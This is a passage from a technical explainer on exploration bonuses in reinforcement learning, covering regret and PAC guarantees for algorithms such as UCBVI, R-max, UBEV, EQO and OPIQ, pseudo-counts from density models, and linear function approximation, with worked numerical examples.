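The middle expression compares the agent's estimate of what π_k earns with what it actually earns. The two differ only because of the bonuses and model errors along π_k's trajectory, and the errors are of the same order as the bonuses. (The symbol ≲ hides a constant and some smaller terms.) The result is simpler for a bandit. The lecture notes *Exploration* show in a few lines that the loss in a round is at most twice the bonus of the arm the agent pulls, because the arm's observed average reward is too high by at most one bonus and the agent adds another.

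An agent can therefore lose a lot only in episodes where it meets large bonuses, and each meeting makes them smaller.

The third step adds them up. Over N visits to one state and action, the terms 1/√n sum to

$$1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}+\dots+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\;\le\;2\sqrt N$$

The sum is about 199 after 10,000 visits and about 1,999 after a million. It grows only about tenfold while the visits grow a hundredfold, so the average per visit falls from 0.02 to 0.002. With SA pairs and T visits in all, the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and it is at most 2√(SAT). Multiplying by 7HL gives the regret of order H√(SAT).

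### Bonuses stored in a value table

UCBVI needs a model of the whole task, while Q-learning needs only its table of values. But a bonus stored in the table can outlast the novelty that earned it, which is the problem that Morere and Ramos describe. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, solve it with the right learning rate. On the t-th visit to a state and action at step h, the update is

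$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\big[r_h(s,a)+V_{h+1}(s')+b_t\big]$$

$$\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},\qquad b_t=c\sqrt{\frac{H^3\ln(SAT/p)}{t}}$$

where c is a constant and p is the accepted probability of failure. The table starts with every entry at H, the highest possible value. α₁ is 1, so the first visit completely overwrites that starting value. After t visits the entry is a weighted average of what the agent saw on each visit, including the bonus it added each time.

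The weights strongly favour recent visits. With H = 10 and 1,000 visits, the latest 100 carry about 68% of the weight and the first 500 together about 0.05%. Jin and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of all the bonuses the entry has taken in is between one and two times the current bonus, b_t.

A plain average, with learning rate 1/t, would also keep the contribution of an entry's own past bonuses to about 2b_t, but the excess passes from each step to the one before it. If the agent goes through the same chain of H states in every episode, and we ignore the cap on the values, a plain average doubles the excess at each step back because it gives the inflated early estimates as much weight as the recent ones. A bonus from the last step of a ten-step episode grows about a thousandfold by the start. With the rate (H+1)/(H+t), the bonus grows by a factor of about (H+1)/(H+½) per step, which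 is only about 60% over ten steps.

Recomputed and stored bonuses both end up of order 1/√n, but stored bonuses can influence the agent for longer. UCBVI recomputes its bonuses, so one visit to the end of a corridor lowers the estimates all the way back to the entrance before the next episode. Q-learning updates the entrance's stored value only when the agent passes through it again, so old optimism about the far end can draw the agent back a few more times. However, Q-learning needs a table of only SAH values instead of a full set of transition probabilities.

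With this bonus, the regret is of order √(H⁴SAT) up to logarithms. A more complicated bonus based on variances reduces it to √(H³SAT) when T is large. Jin and colleagues let the transition probabilities differ between the steps of an episode, which makes the problem harder than the one Azar and colleagues studied and raises the lower bound to √(H²SAT). *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes the remaining factor of √H with another model-free algorithm.

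Optimistic Q-learning has a counterpart to the UCB1 pull count. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) shows that the number of times the algorithm takes an inferior action is at most of order H³/Δ² times a logarithm, plus a term for errors inherited from later steps. Δ is how much worse the action is than the best one in that state. By adding up such losses, researchers have shown that the simpler version's regret is at most of order H⁶SA/Δ_min up to logarithms, where Δ_min is the smallest positive Δ anywhere in the task. According to *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it was still open in October 2026 whether any bound of this kind holds for the variance-based version.

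### What the proofs assume

All these results are for a finite number of states and exact counts. With pseudo-counts, the proofs no longer apply as they stand.

The task must also stay the same from one episode to the next. Suppose that after a million rounds the better of the two slot machines drops from a mean reward of 0.55 to 0.35. UCB1's estimate for that machine is an average over almost a million old pulls, so it would take about as many new ones to bring it down to the other machine's 0.45. UCB1 would keep choosing that machine for most of the next million rounds and lose tens of thousands of units of reward, compared with 249 in the first million.

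The designer also has to specify the range of possible values through H or γ. Qian and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how to set these numbers and that designers often want them as large as possible. The bonus grows with both, so choosing a large H to be cautious makes the agent explore for longer even if the task is short.

The biggest difference from practice is in β. Drago and colleagues tested UCBVI on random problems with only three states and three actions. With the original, simpler bonus, its losses only began to slow at a million episodes, because the bonus was still large by then. For episodes of five steps and a 5% chance of failure, even if the agent spreads its five million steps evenly over the nine state-action pairs, the bonus for each pair is still above 1 at the end, and no single reward in the task is larger than 1. Drago and colleagues also prove a regret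 bound with smaller constants, but for this problem it exceeds the total reward available until about 26 million episodes, so it is uninformative before then.

A tighter bonus helps about as much as we would expect from the slot machines. The time an agent spends on an inferior action is roughly proportional to β², so dividing β by √2 should about halve the regret. When Drago and colleagues reduced the main term of the variance-based bonus by that factor, the regret fell by a factor of 1.87. A better worst-case bound doesn't guarantee this improvement. MVP, whose bound has the best possible rate at every number of episodes, has larger constants, and its regret had not begun to level off on RiverSwim, a standard test in which the agent must keep swimming against a current.

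Users therefore often choose β by trial. For the UCBVI experiments in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), which used small grids and corridors, a search over settings led to a scale of 0.1, whereas the formula would give hundreds or thousands. Auer and colleagues also tried a variant of UCB1 with a smaller bonus, a little over a third of the original for arms like the two above. It did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. The theoretical weights may also be part of why optimistic methods have a reputation for performing poorly in practice. In *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (2022), UCBVI did much worse on a grid of 129 states than methods that explore by adding random noise to their estimates.

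A small β is harmless where an action always has the same result, because one visit reveals that result and leaves no sampling error for the bonus to cover. In a noisy task, a small β may not cover the sampling error, so the first step of the proof is no longer guaranteed. Han and colleagues find a related danger in bandits with normally distributed rewards. If the bonus is too small, the balance equation can still describe a typical run, but average performance over many runs can be much worse, because in a few of them the agent pulls an inferior arm far more often than the equation predicts.

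## Do regret and PAC guarantees mean that the agent ends up with the optimal policy?

An agent can satisfy a regret or PAC bound without ever settling on a task-optimal policy, because a regret bound limits only the total loss and a PAC bound limits only how often the agent acts badly. Whether the agent settles on one depends on details of the bonus that the usual bounds don't show, such as whether the bonus for a neglected action grows over time.

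### Low regret with bad episodes forever

Suppose an agent already knows the best policy but plays the worst one in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After K episodes it has made about √K mistakes, so its regret grows like √K, the same rate as UCBVI's, and its average loss per episode goes to zero. By the millionth episode the mistakes are about 2,000 episodes apart, but they never stop. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses a schedule of this kind to prove that a regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, cannot rule out infinitely many mistakes.

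Standard optimistic methods also make infinitely many mistakes, but for a better reason. The bonuses in UCB1 and UCBVI contain a logarithm that keeps growing, so the agent keeps returning to actions it has neglected.

Anyone who needs a single policy at the end can draw one at random from those the agent played. If the regret after K episodes is at most √(CK), the average loss per episode is at most √(C/K). Since the loss is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the drawn policy is within √(C/K)/δ of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) shows that getting within ε of optimal this way requires K ≥ C/(ε²δ²) episodes. For the two slot machines with means of 0.55 and 0.45, a random draw from UCB1's first million rounds has a 0.25% chance of picking the worse machine.

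In a bandit, it is better still to keep the arm with the highest average reward. UCB1 pulls every arm infinitely often, including the suboptimal ones, so each arm's average converges to its true mean, and from some round on the best arm has the highest average.

### R-max and the fixed tolerance

A PAC guarantee counts only losses larger than a chosen ε, so an agent that loses ε/2 in every episode forever still satisfies it. Many PAC algorithms can behave this way because they stop learning by design.

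R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, is the standard example. The agent treats every state-action pair it has visited fewer than m times as if it led to the highest possible reward, so it heads for such pairs whenever it can reach them. After m visits to a pair, it replaces the optimistic value with the averages it has observed and ignores all later data about that pair.

Suppose the two slot machines have means of 0.55 and 0.54, and the designer asks for ε = 0.2 with a 5% chance of failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, 220 pulls of each machine are enough to bring both averages within 0.1 of the truth. After 440 rounds the agent commits to the machine with the higher average, and there is about a 42% chance that this is the worse one. If it is, the agent loses 0.01 in every round from then on. Over a million rounds the loss is about 10,000, compared with about 1,100 for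 UCB1. None of those rounds is a mistake under the PAC guarantee.

By then the bonus has disappeared, so the policy that maximises the combined reward is also optimal for the task, which settles question (a). The agent still fails to reach that policy because the bonus ran out before the agent had enough data, so question (b) can remain open even when the bonus fades.

Choosing ε smaller than the gap between the best and next-best policies would fix this. For these machines, ε = 0.01 requires pulling each one about 88,000 times. But the designer would have to know the gap, as they would to choose a safe weight for a persistent bonus.

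A PAC guarantee also does not restrict when the agent makes its mistakes. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, point out that the agent may act almost optimally for a long time and then return to bad behaviour.

### One guarantee for every tolerance

Dann and colleagues proposed the uniform-PAC guarantee to close these gaps. Let N(ε) be the number of episodes, over the agent's whole life, in which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal. The guarantee is

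$$\Pr\big(\text{for all }\varepsilon>0:\; N(\varepsilon)\le F(1/\varepsilon,\ \ln(1/\delta))\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

where F is a polynomial that may also depend on the numbers of states and actions and the episode length. An ordinary PAC guarantee fixes ε first. Here one run of the algorithm has to satisfy the bound at every ε.

For any ε, only finitely many episodes have a loss above ε, so after the last of them every loss is at most ε. Since this holds for every ε in the same run, the losses converge to zero. If the agent plays only deterministic policies in a finite MDP, the losses can take only finitely many values, so they are exactly zero from some episode on.

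A regret bound follows too. The total loss over K episodes is the number of episodes with a loss above ε, added up over all ε. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states the conversion as an integral. If N(ε) is at most C/ε², it gives

$$\text{regret}(K)\;\le\;\int_0^H\min\{K,\;C/\varepsilon^2\}\,d\varepsilon\;\le\;2\sqrt{CK}$$

The two expressions inside the minimum are equal at ε = √(C/K), and the integral on each side of that point is at most √(CK).

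The bonus has to meet two conditions. It must stay large enough to cover the sampling error at every visit count, with no cut-off like R-max's m. And it must not grow while the agent leaves an action alone. Dann and colleagues achieve both with an algorithm called UBEV, whose bonus is built from

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln n+\ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of visits to that state and action at that step of the episode. (For n below 3 they set the first term to zero.) The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from the true mean over an infinite sequence of samples. It barely grows, from 2.6 at a million visits to 3.0 at a billion. A single ln n would also work. What matters is that the numerator depends on the action's own count and not on the time.

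The table compares the two bonuses on the slot machines that have means of 0.55 and 0.45, with δ = 0.05, assuming the averages stay close to the true means.

| Rounds | Pulls of the worse arm, UCB1 | Pulls of the worse arm, UBEV |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 249 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 1,732 | 848 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,494 | 976 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4,128 | 1,043 |
| No limit | unlimited | 1,046 |

In experiments on random MDPs with up to 200 states, Dann and colleagues found that UBEV also learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that was nearly identical except for its bonus.

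The drawback is a small chance of being wrong forever. If the better machine starts with a long enough run of bad luck, its average plus its bonus falls below 0.45 and UBEV never pulls it again, whereas UCB1 always returns to it eventually. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can stop exploring without risking a permanent mistake. Suppose an agent stops trying the 0.45 machine after some finite number of pulls. If that machine really paid 0.65, there would still be a tiny chance of seeing the same results, and the agent would then lose 0.1 per round forever. Its expected regret would therefore grow in proportion to time. So an agent that keeps its expected regret sublinear on every two-armed bandit must keep trying both arms forever.

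Uniform-PAC also does not limit how late the last bad episode can come. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a stronger guarantee, which bounds the loss in each round by an amount that shrinks over time. Algorithms that permanently eliminate inferior arms achieve a bound of order 1/√t, so an arm that is worse than the best by Δ is eliminated after about 1/Δ² rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm with a double-logarithm bonus can still pull such an arm after about 1/Δ⁴ rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 rounds instead of 100 at Δ = 0.1. The paper's elimination method for MDPs is impractical because it has to enumerate every deterministic policy.

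A policy certificate is more practical. Steier describes it as a bound on the current policy's loss, which the algorithm computes from its data in each episode. The user can wait for an episode with a small enough certificate and keep that episode's policy.

### Earning reward while learning can slow the search

A low-regret agent spends most of its time on actions that already look good. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this can be a poor way to find the best policy.

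In their example, the best action in the starting state leads to a rare state with probability p and otherwise to a common one. A worse action always leads to the rare state. The agent has to learn what to do in both states. Suppose p is 0.001 and the right action in the rare state is better by 0.1. The agent then needs about 1/0.1² = 100 visits there, ignoring constants and logarithms. A low-regret agent mostly takes the best first action, so it needs about 100,000 episodes to collect those visits, compared with about 100 for an agent that always takes the worse first action.

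A mistake in the rare state lowers reward by only 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per episode on average, so an agent with a tolerance above that can ignore it. But in a second example from Wagenmaker and colleagues, with S states, a low-regret agent needs at least on the order of S/ε episodes to find a policy within ε of optimal. Their algorithm, Moca, finds the exact optimum in a number of episodes that is polynomial in S and does not grow as ε shrinks.

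Moca explores using only a bonus. It trains exploration policies with a reward of 1 for state-action pairs that need more data and 0 for all others. It computes the final policy separately, using the task rewards it has observed, so the bonus is not part of the objective that policy maximizes.

This is consistent with the worst-case theory, in which running a low-regret algorithm and drawing one of its policies is as good as any method. The difference appears on problems easier than the worst case. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022) extends the result to large state spaces in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. In this setting, low-regret methods can be at least d times slower than necessary.

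### How fast can the bonus shrink?

Strehl and Littman's bonus, β/√n, shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. Kolter and Ng tried a bonus that shrinks much faster:

$$\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)},\qquad \beta=2H^2$$

Kolter and Ng also use a different standard of success, the Bayes-optimal policy. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible MDP, and updates it with every observation. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return under that prior, including the reward the agent collects while it is still learning. Computing this policy is usually infeasible, but Kolter and Ng prove that an agent using their simple bonus comes within ε of its expected return on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

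The rate 1/n suits this goal because, after n observations of a state and action, one more changes the agent's estimated transition probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. The reward the agent can still gain from learning shrinks at about the same rate, and the bonus only has to be as large as that gain.

An exploration bonus may not cover the error in the agent's estimates, so the agent can settle on the wrong policy. Kolter and Ng prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee if its bonus is at most β/n^p for a constant β and some p above ½. Their counterexample is a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise 0. Arm 2 always gives the same reward, slightly less than ¾, and the agent knows its exact value.

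With p = 1 and β = 1, the construction sets arm 2's payment at ¾ − 3/64, about 0.703. After 22 pulls of arm 1, the bonus is about 0.045. If 14 or fewer of those pulls have paid, arm 1's average is at most 0.636, and arm 1 looks worse than arm 2 even with the bonus. This happens in about 16% of runs. The agent then switches to arm 2. Pulling arm 2 gives it no new information and leaves arm 1's average and bonus unchanged, so the agent never switches back and loses 0.047 per round forever.

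A larger β reduces the permanent loss but doesn't eliminate it. At p = 1, the construction needs about 64β²/3 pulls, and the permanent loss is 3/(64β). For any constant β, some bandit has a gap small enough to trap the agent in a suboptimal policy.

Even a bonus of β/√n shrinks slightly too fast for an agent that never stops learning. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of an average occasionally exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n, so UBEV needs the extra ln ln n.

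In Kolter and Ng's experiment on a five-state chain, the agent earned more reward with the faster-shrinking bonus than with Strehl and Littman's when each bonus used its best β, which was 2.5 for both. The theoretical value of β for the faster-shrinking bonus would have been 72. Kolter and Ng did not consider permanent mistakes a serious concern in this experiment.

### The same bonus with optimal regret

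Lee and Oh (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism*, also use a bonus of the form β/n. Their algorithm, EQO, has regret of order H√(SAK) over K episodes, which is the best possible rate once K is at least about S³A. This seems to contradict Kolter and Ng's theorem, but β is not a constant in EQO. Leaving out logarithms, Lee and Oh set it as follows:

| Goal | β |
|---|---|
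| Low regret over K episodes, with K known | proportional to H√(K/(SA)) |
| Low regret with no fixed end | the same, with the current episode number in place of K, updated each time it doubles |
| PAC guarantee at tolerance ε | proportional to H²/ε |

Kolter and Ng fix β first and then construct a bandit for which it fails. Lee and Oh fix the tolerance or the number of episodes first and then choose β. For a two-armed bandit with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives a β of about 3,850. The permanent loss in Kolter and Ng's construction is then 3/(64β), or about 0.000012, far below the tolerance of 0.1. Similarly, if β grows like √K, the loss per round is of order 1/√K, so the total over K rounds is of order √K, which the regret bound allows.

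The proof of EQO's regret relaxes the optimism that UCBVI's proof needs. The sampling error of an average is roughly √(variance/n), and for any positive λ,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance}}{n}}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\text{variance}+\frac{1}{2\lambda n}$$

The bonus covers the 1/n term but not the variance term, which the proof allows. The estimates can therefore fall below the true optimal values, but only by a limited amount, a property Lee and Oh call quasi-optimism. When β is set for a PAC guarantee, the shortfall is at most 3ε/16. A smaller λ reduces the shortfall but requires a larger bonus. Over K episodes, the shortfall adds about λHK to the regret and exploration adds about HSA/λ. Setting λ = √(SA/K) makes these two terms equal and gives regret of order H√(SAK).

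So EQO either stops trying some actions or keeps trying them forever, depending on β. With a constant β, it can settle on a policy that is slightly worse than optimal, as R-max can. With a β that grows like √k, where k is the episode number, the bonus for a neglected action keeps rising and the agent keeps returning to it. In a bandit with a fixed gap, the number of pulls of the worse arm then grows like √k, much faster than the logarithmic growth under UCB1. Still, on RiverSwim with 30 and 40 states, EQO had lower regret over 100,000 episodes than five earlier algorithms, including MVP.

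Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, extend quasi-optimism to discounted tasks that never reset. Their agent takes a weighted average of the estimated reward and its own uncertainty, with more weight on the uncertainty when it is large, instead of adding a bonus to the full task reward. The uncertainty and its weight each shrink like 1/√n, so their product again shrinks like 1/n. For the twenty-state problem where Strehl and Littman's bound was 8 × 10¹⁷ steps, Ma and Lee's is about 4 × 10⁹, leaving out constants and logarithms in both.

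### When finding out is not worth it

Kolter and Ng's theorem also applies to the Bayes-optimal policy, which may never find the task-optimal policy. For example, the caterpillar from Lidayan and colleagues gets a reward of 21 per step on the weed and loses 5 each way travelling between the weed and the bush. The bush has food worth 150 per step one time in ten and none otherwise.

Eating the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − γ). Going to look, and then staying or returning depending on what is there, is worth

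$$-5+\gamma\left[0.1\cdot\frac{150}{1-\gamma}+0.9\left(-5\gamma+\gamma^2\,\frac{21}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]$$

At γ = 0.95, the value Lidayan and colleagues use, the weed is worth 420 and looking is worth 600, so a Bayes-optimal caterpillar goes to look. At γ = 0.8, the weed is worth 105 and looking is worth 100.5, so it stays. The choice changes at a γ of about 0.815.

In the one world out of ten where the bush has food, a caterpillar that stays at γ = 0.8 gets only 105, while the task-optimal policy is worth 595.

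A caterpillar can also stay at the weed because of a planning error. Suppose γ is 0.95 again, but the caterpillar plans as if it would never learn anything new. It compares eating the weed forever, worth 420, with moving to the bush and staying there whatever it finds, worth 280 on average. It stays at the weed and loses 180 in expected return because it ignores the option of coming back. An exploration bonus can correct this error.

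At γ = 0.8 there is no error to correct, but a bonus still changes the outcome. A one-time bonus of 5 for the first trip raises the combined reward for looking to 105.5, slightly more than the weed's 105. The caterpillar then ends up with the task-optimal policy whichever world it is in, but its expected discounted task reward falls from 105 to 100.5.

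## What becomes of the guarantees when visits can only be estimated?

The tabular proofs require exact visit counts, but in large problems observations rarely repeat, so nearly every count is 0 or 1 and can't be used to tell familiar observations from new ones. Researchers therefore use estimated counts, which are shared across similar observations. An estimate can be too high or too low, and the two errors affect the final policy very differently.

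### A count from two probabilities

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, start from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible observation and updates itself after each one. Let ρ be the probability of an observation x before the agent sees it, and ρ' its probability just after. If the model worked by counting, ρ would be some count N̂ divided by some total n̂, and one more sighting would add 1 to both:

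$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}$$

These are two equations with two unknowns. Putting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second gives n̂ = (1 − ρ')/(ρ' − ρ), and therefore

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

This is the pseudo-count. If one more sighting barely changes the probability, the denominator is small and the pseudo-count is large.

Viteri and colleagues use a predictor that makes the formula easy to check. It has four symbols and adds one to the count of each, so after t observations, N of them x, it gives x a probability of (N + 1)/(t + 4). Suppose x has appeared in 2 of 6 observations. Then ρ is 3/10, and one more observation of x would raise it to ρ' = 4/11. The total is n̂ = (1 − ρ')/(ρ' − ρ) = (7/11)/(7/110) = 10, and the pseudo-count is N̂ = ρn̂ = 3. In general, n̂ is t + 4 and N̂ is N + 1.

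With such a predictor, the bonus 1/√N̂ fades as it should. Viteri and colleagues show that an agent can collect a total bonus of at most 4√H in H steps, so over a million steps the average is at most 0.004 per step.

### What the limit theorem proves

Most density models don't count, so Bellemare and colleagues ask how N̂ compares with the true count N in the long run. They take an infinite sequence of observations in which the share of each observation x settles at some value μ. They also assume that two ratios have limits. The first, r, is the model's probability for x divided by its observed share. The second, ṙ, is the change in the model's probability after one more sighting divided by the change in the observed share, and it must be positive. Then

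$$\frac{\hat N}{N}\;\to\;\frac{r}{\dot r}\cdot\frac{1-\mu r}{1-\mu}$$

If the model converges to the true shares and changes at the same rate as they do, both ratios are 1 and the pseudo-count is right in the limit.

Suppose an agent has seen 100 doors, 50 of them red and round and 50 blue and square. Its density model learns colours and shapes separately and multiplies their probabilities, so it gives red round doors a probability of 0.25. Another red round door would raise this to (51/101)², about 0.255, which gives a pseudo-count of 37.4 when the true count is 50. Their ratio, about 0.748, is close to the limit of 0.75 that the theorem gives for r = 0.5, ṙ = 1 and μ = 0.5.

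But the model also gives red square doors, which the agent has never seen, a probability of 0.25 and a pseudo-count of 37.4. The bonus for the first red square door is therefore 0.16 instead of the maximum. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the observed share of red square doors is zero and the first ratio has no limit.

The condition on ṙ concerns how fast the model learns. If a model moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation, the formula gives n̂ = 1/α − 1, whatever the model has seen. The table shows the result for an observation that makes up a tenth of the total.

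| Step size α after n observations | Pseudo-count at n = 1 million | Bonus | Pseudo-count at n = 100 million | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 100,000 | 0.003 | 10,000,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1/n^(2/3) | 1,000 | 0.03 | 21,500 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 throughout | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |

The middle row is an example from Bellemare and colleagues. The model's probabilities converge to the right values, but ṙ is infinite and the pseudo-count falls ever further behind the true count. With a constant step size the bonus never fades, so it is a persistent bonus and can change which policy is best. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires a learning rate that decays over time. Designers who keep the rate constant so that a network can go on adapting don't meet this condition.

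Even for a model that meets its conditions, the limit theorem does not provide a regret or PAC bound. It concerns a sequence of observations, and an agent that follows its own bonuses is not guaranteed to produce one in which each state's share of visits stabilizes. The theorem also doesn't bound how long the pseudo-count takes to become accurate, and it doesn't involve the agent's value estimates.

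The gap matters most for actions that the agent rarely takes. The share of steps on which a good agent takes inferior actions shrinks to zero, as with UCB1 and the worse slot machine, so μ is zero for them. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which the true count grows like ln n while a smoothing term in the density model grows like √n. After a million steps, the agent has seen the observation about 14 times, but its pseudo-count is about 1,000. The bonus is then 0.03 instead of 0.27, which may be too small to make the agent retry an action it has misjudged.

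Bellemare and colleagues were confident that pseudo-counts could lead to guarantees outside the tabular setting, but they did not prove any.

### Overcounting is worse than undercounting

*Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) uses pseudo-counts in Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB algorithm. It examines what happens to the algorithm's finite-time PAC guarantee if the pseudo-count always stays within fixed factors of the true count.

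If the pseudo-count is always half the true count, the bonus is too large by a factor of √2. The guarantee still holds, and the bound on the number of bad steps doubles. If the pseudo-count is always twice the true count, the bonus is too small by the same factor, and the probability that the guarantee fails is no longer at most δ. Their bound on it becomes

$$\frac{\delta}{2}+SAm\left(\frac{\delta}{2SAm}\right)^{1/2}$$

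For the twenty-state problem from earlier, with 40 state-action pairs, m at three trillion and δ at 0.05, this bound is more than a million. A bound above 1 on a probability guarantees nothing. The agent may still succeed, since the theoretical β is far larger than most problems need.

A designer who knows that the pseudo-count is never more than twice the true count can restore the guarantee by multiplying β by √2. If the pseudo-count is also never less than half the true count, the corrected agent needs at most four times as many samples as one using true counts. These factors are hard to know, and for the red square door no finite factor exists.

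Ali Taïga and colleagues also analyse an agent that deliberately treats similar states as one. The number of bad steps then depends on the number of groups instead of the number of states, which can be far larger. But the agent is only guaranteed to come within a fixed distance of the optimum, and that distance depends on how different the grouped states are. They prove that the best policy for the groups can be suboptimal in the real task, however long the agent trains.

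### What goes wrong with a neural network

Neural networks make the estimates harder to control. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, list the pseudo-count formula's requirements for a density model. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, seeing a state must never make that state less likely under the model, and the model must update exactly once per visit. The last requirement rules out training on batches, the usual way to train networks. If an update does make the state less likely, the formula gives a negative count.

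**The bonus can vanish too early.** Training a network on familiar states also changes its output for states the agent has never reached. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem with DORA, a method that learns a count-like quantity by starting a second value function at 1 and training it towards 0. In a table, only visited entries fall, but the network's output soon fell almost everywhere, and the agent never found the goal of a maze. As with R-max, the bonus ran out before the agent had enough data, so the answer to question (b) is no, even though the bonus is gone.

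**The bonus can also remain for familiar states.** A constant learning rate has this effect, as the table shows, and so does forgetting. With α at 0.001, if the observation that made up a tenth of all observations then does not appear for 5,000 steps, its pseudo-count drops from 100 to about 0.7 and its bonus rises from 0.1 to 1.2, as if it were new.

**Stored bonuses can become too large as visits accumulate.** Many deep learning agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Lobel and colleagues' agent computes the bonus at the time of the visit and stores it with the rest of the transition, so it later trains on out-of-date bonuses. With exact counts the error is modest. After 10,000 visits to a state, the current bonus is 0.01 and the average of all the stored bonuses is 0.02. Unlike in Q-learning with a plain average, the excess doesn't double at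 each step back, because the agent recomputes the value of the next state whenever it trains.

With shared counts the error can be much larger. Suppose the agent sees one screen, stores a bonus of 1, and then sees 9,999 screens so similar that the count estimator treats them as the same. The bonus for the first screen should now be 0.01. But if the value network distinguishes the screens, it will keep learning a bonus of 1 for the first one as long as that transition stays in the buffer. Rashid and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the counts each time they sample a transition.

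The opposite mismatch also occurs. Bellemare and colleagues point out that their value network learned much more slowly than their density model, so a state's bonus can disappear before the network has passed it back to the states that lead there.

**Value estimates start too low.** Optimistic Q-learning starts its table at H, but networks usually start near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. Rashid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single state and two actions, one with a reward of 0.1 and the other with a reward of 1. A greedy agent with both estimates at zero picks an action at random. If it picks the worse one, that estimate rises above zero, and the agent never tries the other. Adding a bonus to the reward makes this worse, because the agent receives the bonus only for the action it has taken.

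Setting the network's initial output high doesn't help for long, since a little training changes the output for untried actions too. Rashid and colleagues' algorithm, OPIQ, keeps the optimism outside the network:

$$Q^{+}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^{M}}$$

The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to estimate the value of the next state. With C = 1 and M = 2, the worse action has a Q⁺ of about 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 after one try, ignoring the ordinary count bonus. The untried better action has a Q⁺ of 1, so the agent tries it next.

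In the tabular case, OPIQ with M of at least 1 has the same order of regret as optimistic Q-learning. A smaller M adds a term of order H^(1+M)·SA·T^(1−M), which is nearly linear in T when M is near zero. Removing either the optimism in action selection or the ordinary count bonus can make the regret linear even on simple problems.

Only OPIQ and reduced versions of it found the goal in the maze. One of these versions differed from a standard agent with a count bonus only in using Q⁺ to choose actions, and it found the goal while the standard agent did not. But the regret theorem doesn't cover these experiments, which used a neural network and counted states by hashing images into a smaller number of codes.

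### Linear models keep a guarantee

Guarantees do survive when values are linear in known features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe each state and action by a vector φ of d numbers, and assume that both the reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in φ. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, fits the value of each step by least squares, working back from the end of the episode, and adds the bonus

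$$\beta\sqrt{\varphi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\varphi},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\text{past visits}}\varphi\varphi^{\top}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The quantity 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as the number of samples the agent has in the direction of φ. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, it is n + 1, and the bonus is the familiar β/√(n + 1).

Suppose door A has the features (1, 0) and door B has (0, 1), and the agent has tried each 99 times, so both entries on the diagonal of Λ are 100. Door C has the features (½, ½), so half the time it leads where A leads and half the time where B leads. The agent has never tried C, but C's effective count is 200 and its bonus is only 0.07β. If the agent had never tried B either, C's effective count would be about 4 and its bonus 0.5β.

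A small bonus is correct for door C, even though the agent hasn't tried it, because the same assumption that extends the count to C also lets the agent work out C's value from A and B. The small bonus for the red square door was a mistake because the density model's pseudo-counts had no such connection to the values.

With β of order dH, up to logarithms, the regret of LSVI-UCB is at most of order

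$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$$

with high probability, again up to logarithms. The numbers of states and actions don't appear, so the bound holds even for infinitely many states. By drawing one of the policies it has played at random, the agent can also get within ε of optimal after about d³H⁴/ε² steps, with at least constant probability. The bound is loose when the features are just a table. For forty state-action pairs, d is 40, and the dependence on d makes the bound 40 times worse than the dependence on SA in the best tabular bound.

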